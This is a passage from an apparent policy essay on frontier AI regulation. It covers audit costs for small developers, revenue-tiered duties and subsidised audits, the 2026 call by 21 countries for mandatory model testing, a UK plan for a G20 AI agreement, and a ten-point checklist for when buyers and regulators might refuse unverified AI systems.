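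A fixed audit cost is a heavier burden on smaller developers. A $1 million audit takes 0.005% of the revenue of a developer that earns $20 billion a year and 5% of the revenue of one that earns $20 million. Leading developers may still have other reasons to want safety rules, and a rule can reduce risk even if it also protects incumbents. Designers should look for versions that reduce risk but protect incumbents less.

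The most common answer is to scale duties to a developer's size. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, presents the bill's tiers as a way to focus oversight on the largest developers. Both the bill and SB 315 exempt a typical start-up from audits. The objection is therefore weak against these laws as written, though it could become stronger again if buyers and insurers began to demand the same audits from everyone. The exemption also covers small developers with dangerous models, so tests of what a model can do should eventually replace revenue as the trigger for audits.

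Subsidised audits avoid that problem. SB 315 already makes large developers pay proportional fees to cover the cost of running the law. A 0.01% revenue levy on developers that together earn $200 billion would raise $20 million, enough for 40 AAL-1 audits at $500,000 each. It would pay for fewer audits while auditors are scarce. A public body should distribute the money so that large developers don't choose who examines their rivals.

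A standards body should also admit any firm that passes its published test, at a published price and within a fixed time. Competitors shouldn't vote on applications. This matters for the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which three of the largest developers are planning. If they write the test around closed models, for example by requiring the developer to be able to switch off every copy, no open-weight developer can pass. Some open models may be too dangerous to release, but an auditor should have to show that for the particular model.

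### Twenty-one countries and the G20

On 22 September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, called for mandatory testing of frontier models before release. The countries include Australia, Canada, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore and Spain (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The group wants qualified outside experts to have enough access to judge the risks, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. It also suggests that the United Nations consider a new body to set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI reaches agreed levels of ability.

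The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign the statement, so its 21 signatories don't include the governments with direct power over most of the leading developers. The signatories have more leverage over supplies and sales. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only company that makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips, and the EU is a market few developers would give up. But the statement doesn't say that its signatories would withhold anything from countries that refuse.

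The Associated Press reported in December that Prime Minister Andy Burnham hoped to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of major economies, to negotiate a global agreement on AI. Leaders would ratify it in Manchester in November 2027. The National describes the plan as a regulatory "coalition of the willing", with details to come at a G20 meeting in Florida later in December.

The G20 works by consensus, so an agreement there would need both the United States and China, and either could insist on a text that changes nothing. This is the shallow treaty with many members that Barrett's model predicts. A coalition of willing countries could start with stricter rules and fewer members, but it would need something like Nordhaus's tariff to grow. Britain could try for both. The whole G20 might agree on reporting incidents, which is a small burden, while members of a smaller group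 recognise one another's audits and buy only verified systems for their public services.

### When to stop accepting unverified systems

Sooner or later, a buyer, platform or regulator has to decide whether to refuse unverified systems altogether. Doing so too early cuts off useful services and careful firms that are still waiting for an auditor. Before setting a date, whoever is responsible should be able to tick off the following:

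1. **The rule names a use.** "Ordering medicines" is a workable scope. "All AI" is not.
2. **Customers have somewhere to go.** At least two unrelated suppliers offer verified systems for that use and can serve the customers of the unverified ones.
3. **Firms can get an audit in time.** If 12 firms are waiting and auditors finish eight audits a year, the date should be at least 18 months away.
4. **Small firms have had a real offer.** A subsidised audit or lighter check has been open to them for six months or more.
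5. **Other proof counts.** A firm that passed an equivalent check elsewhere, or that comes from a country outside the agreement, can show its evidence and appeal against a refusal.
6. **Refusal prevents more harm than it causes.** If staff must process 1,000 refused orders by hand at $50 each, refusal costs $50,000. It is worthwhile if it prevents 40 bad orders that would have cost $2,000 each.
7. **Someone is measuring leakage.** The measurements began before the rule, and they show where refused users go.
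8. **Every firm knows the dates.** The schedule gives one date for warnings, one for limited permissions and one for refusal.
9. **Emergencies have an exception.** A named person can approve an unverified system for a few days and must record why.
10. **The rule can be reversed.** The text states what would suspend it, such as the discovery that a major auditor had approved systems without testing them.

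If only the third condition fails, the date should change, but the rest of the plan can stay the same. If the second fails, refusing unverified systems would leave people without a service they need, so it is better to limit what those systems may do until a second supplier has passed verification.
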